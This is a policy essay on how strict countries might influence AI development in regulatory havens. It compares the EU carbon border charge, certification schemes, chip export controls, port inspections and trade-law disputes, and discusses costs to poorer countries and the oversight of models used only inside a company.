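To reduce foreign pollution, the EU charges for the emissions from making steel. Inspecting the steel wouldn't work, because steel from a dirty mill can be just as good as steel from a clean one. European producers need permits for their emissions. Since 1 January 2026, EU firms that import aluminium, cement, electricity, iron and steel, hydrogen or fertilisers have also had to pay a carbon price under the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026).

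The price follows the EU's own permit auctions. It was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide for imports in the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 in the second, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*. Importers don't pay for every tonne, because European producers still receive some permits free and importers get a matching allowance. The formula in EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* also subtracts any carbon tax already paid.

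Suppose making a tonne of steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the allowance covers 1.3 tonnes, and the producer paid €15 in carbon tax at home. Only the price is a real figure here. For steel imported in the first quarter, the importer owes

(2 − 1.3) × €75.36 − €15 = €37.75

If a cleaner mill released 1.5 tonnes and paid no tax at home, the importer would owe only €15.07. This gives the foreign producer a reason to cut emissions and its government a reason to tax carbon itself, since otherwise the EU collects the money. In November 2026 the EU set detailed rules for deducting carbon costs paid abroad and explicitly included Turkey's emissions trading system (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*).

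It's too early to know whether the charge reduces leakage. Importers can't buy the certificates they need for 2026 until 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Industrial emissions under the EU's permit system fell by 3.3 percent in 2025, but that was before the charge took effect. There are early signs that the charge is influencing other governments. Britain is preparing its own, though it would cost importers significantly less (Silva, 2026, *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*).

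The charge also has gaps. It covers imported steel but not most machines made from it, and the Commission has proposed adding 180 downstream steel and aluminium products (Silva (2026), in *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension*). Saleem and Gozgor warn in ProMarket that narrow coverage encourages companies to process goods slightly or send them through third countries. A steelmaker with a clean mill and a dirty one can also ship the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere without cutting its emissions. An AI developer that makes a compliant version only for Europe would be doing much the same.

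Regulators can base a carbon charge on tonnes of carbon dioxide, but an AI charge would require measuring the risk a developer took while training a model, and there is no agreed unit for that risk. Proposals for AI therefore tend to bar trade instead of taxing it.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies. To pass, a country would have to adopt minimum safety standards and show that it can enforce them. Certified countries would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

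Under one version of the standards, each country would license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The suggested threshold for models is 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would not be allowed to rent the chips to an unlicensed developer.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign government supervises its airlines to international standards. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines couldn't add new American routes until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. The restriction applied to well-run airlines too, which gave them a reason to demand a better regulator but also penalized them for their government's failure.

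Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Countries usually prefer to let others punish those that break the rules. Under this proposal, a country that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, so doing nothing would hurt it more than helping to enforce the rules. But the arrangement could collapse if one or two large markets left.

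The effect of an import bar depends heavily on the size of the group that imposes it. Suppose a haven gains $2 billion a year from its light rules and earns $3 billion from exports made with AI. If certified countries buy a tenth of those exports, the bar costs the haven $0.3 billion, so it keeps its light rules. If they buy more than two-thirds, the bar costs it more than $2 billion, so it does better by joining the group.

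A country might also pass the required law and never enforce it. Trager and colleagues would check how well the law works as well as whether it exists, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. To limit the risk that inspectors learn or leak how to build dangerous systems, national regulators would inspect the most advanced companies themselves. The proposal does not cover military AI.

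### Controlling chips

Few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Governments with authority over these companies can influence AI training even in countries that have no AI rules. American licensing rules already apply to chips abroad, and since November they have covered some chips that Chinese companies rent overseas.

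The American rules mostly treat customers according to nationality, so a careful Chinese laboratory may be unable to get chips that a careless developer in a friendly country can buy. Licences would have to depend on how carefully developers work in order to discourage havens. Trager and colleagues would tie chip exports to certification and explore a register of who owns which chips. They also point to existing export-control groups, whose members agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell.

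Chip controls can reach large training runs more easily than small ones or the use of finished models. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^24 operations would need 1,000 for 29 days. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would need 1,000 in five years. Running a finished model can take only a handful of chips.

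Chip controls also reduce the seller's sales and encourage buyers to develop their own chips, which would eventually end the seller's power over those buyers.

The table shows how far strict countries could reach into a haven without its government's consent.

| Activity in the haven | Duty attached to sales | Certification with an import bar | Chip control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model to sell in strict countries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
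| Training one to sell only elsewhere | No | Only through pressure on the haven's government | Yes, if the developer needs new chips |
| Training one for the developer's own use | No | Only through pressure on the haven's government | Yes, if the developer needs new chips |
| Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model | Only if someone sells the result there | Only through pressure on the haven's government | No |

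### Port inspectors and flags of convenience

Shipping shows what strict countries can do when governments have agreed on minimum standards but some don't enforce them. A flag of convenience, as in Nussbaum's comparison, is a registry that shipowners choose for its light rules. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil.

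In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors check each ship against international conventions and can detain a dangerous one until the owner repairs it. Ships whose flag state never ratified a convention get no easier treatment. The authorities also rank flags by their ships' record and inspect ships from low-ranked flags more often. Delays are expensive, so owners have a reason to choose a better-ranked flag and flag states have a reason to improve. Liberia has been in the top group of the ranking for many years.

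Inspectors see a ship only in port. In 2013 engineers on the *Caribbean Princess*, a cruise ship registered in Bermuda, used a hidden pipe to dump oily waste off the English coast. The authorities found out because a newly hired engineer reported it when the ship reached Southampton. American prosecutors relied largely on false records that the ship had carried into American ports, and its owner agreed in 2016 to pay $40 million. A country could likewise punish an AI developer for lying about training it did abroad, even if the country had no authority over the training itself.

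Some ships avoid strict ports. Hundreds of old tankers now carry Russian and Iranian oil to countries with looser checks. An AI developer with enough customers outside the strict countries could likewise avoid doing business in them.

Port inspectors also had conventions to enforce, and AI has no equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions cover much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen of them define the models they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The same model could therefore be regulated in one country but not in another, so a foreign inspector has no common test to apply.

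### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to agree some common standards when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
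3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Requirements for reporting and independent checks would be the easiest to enforce abroad. A regulator could ask for an incident record or an auditor's certificate, much as a port inspector asks for a ship's papers. A requirement for human control is harder to enforce, because experts would first have to agree on a test for it.

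So far the compact is only a proposal. The British government's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement includes no threshold for which models would count and no penalty for countries that refuse. G20 agreements usually aren't legally binding either. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part, and without them the compact would miss most frontier developers.

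Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could start and admit others later. Britain has also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which could help those that can't test frontier models themselves. An agreement without the United States and China would still need some way to influence their developers, such as control over access to its members' markets.

### Protectionism and retaliation

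A government can use safety as an excuse to keep out foreign competitors. A dispute over shrimp suggests how trade law might distinguish such protectionism from genuine rules. In the 1990s the United States barred shrimp from countries it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify an import bar but ruled that the United States had applied this one unfairly, because it had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then began to accept different programmes that worked about as well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rule.

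A ban on AI imports would be more likely to survive a WTO challenge if it judged foreign rules by their results and gave every country the same route to certification. But the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since 2019, so WTO law now gives exporters less protection.

Retaliation has made the EU back down from a similar rule before. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the emissions of flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside its airspace. China forbade its airlines to take part, Congress authorized the American government to do the same, and Chinese orders for Airbus planes stalled. That November the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

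Supporters of import bars can reply that the EU acted alone, and that a large group of countries would be harder to punish. Exporting countries may also find the carbon border charge easier to accept because it deducts what producers have already paid at home. Neither point helps much with AI, since the American government would probably defend its developers at least as firmly as it defended its airlines.

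### Costs to poorer countries

Paperwork costs small exporters more relative to their sales. If documenting an AI system costs $100,000, that is 0.1 percent of European sales for a firm that sells $100 million there, but 20 percent for one that sells $500,000. Okoro and Radeljić studied how the AI Act affects organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and found that European customers may demand audits, warranties and test results through contracts even where the Act itself doesn't apply. A small firm that uses another company's model may be unable to get the documents it needs from that supplier.

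Okoro and Radeljić recommend guidance written for firms outside the EU, and say European customers' demands should be in proportion to the risk. They also note that all four countries already have data protection and financial rules that cover part of the work.

Trager and colleagues propose that the international organisation monitor companies in countries that can't afford an AI regulator, if the government requests it. Aviation offers a precedent, as experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped to train Kyrgyzstan's officials after a 2016 audit found problems there. Richer countries would have to keep paying for such help, and poorer ones would want a say in the standards.

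### AI that never leaves the company

A developer could train a model, never sell it, and use it to design drugs. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would in principle cover those drugs, but a customs officer can't tell from a pill whether an unlicensed model designed it. Trager and colleagues mention the systems that track certified timber from the forest to the shop, though an idea would be much harder to track through a laboratory.

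Their answer relies more on monitoring computing. Data centres would have to report customers who train frontier models, and regulators could check that a project ran on the hardware its developer had named. This should detect very large training runs in rented data centres. A developer with its own data centre would be reporting on itself, so regulators would also need chip sales records, inspections and employees willing to speak up, like the engineer at Southampton.

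California's SB 53 covers internal use of models, but the state may struggle to enforce it against a company with no ties to California. Use of a finished model is also much harder to detect than training, because it may look like any other customer's work to the data centre's operator.
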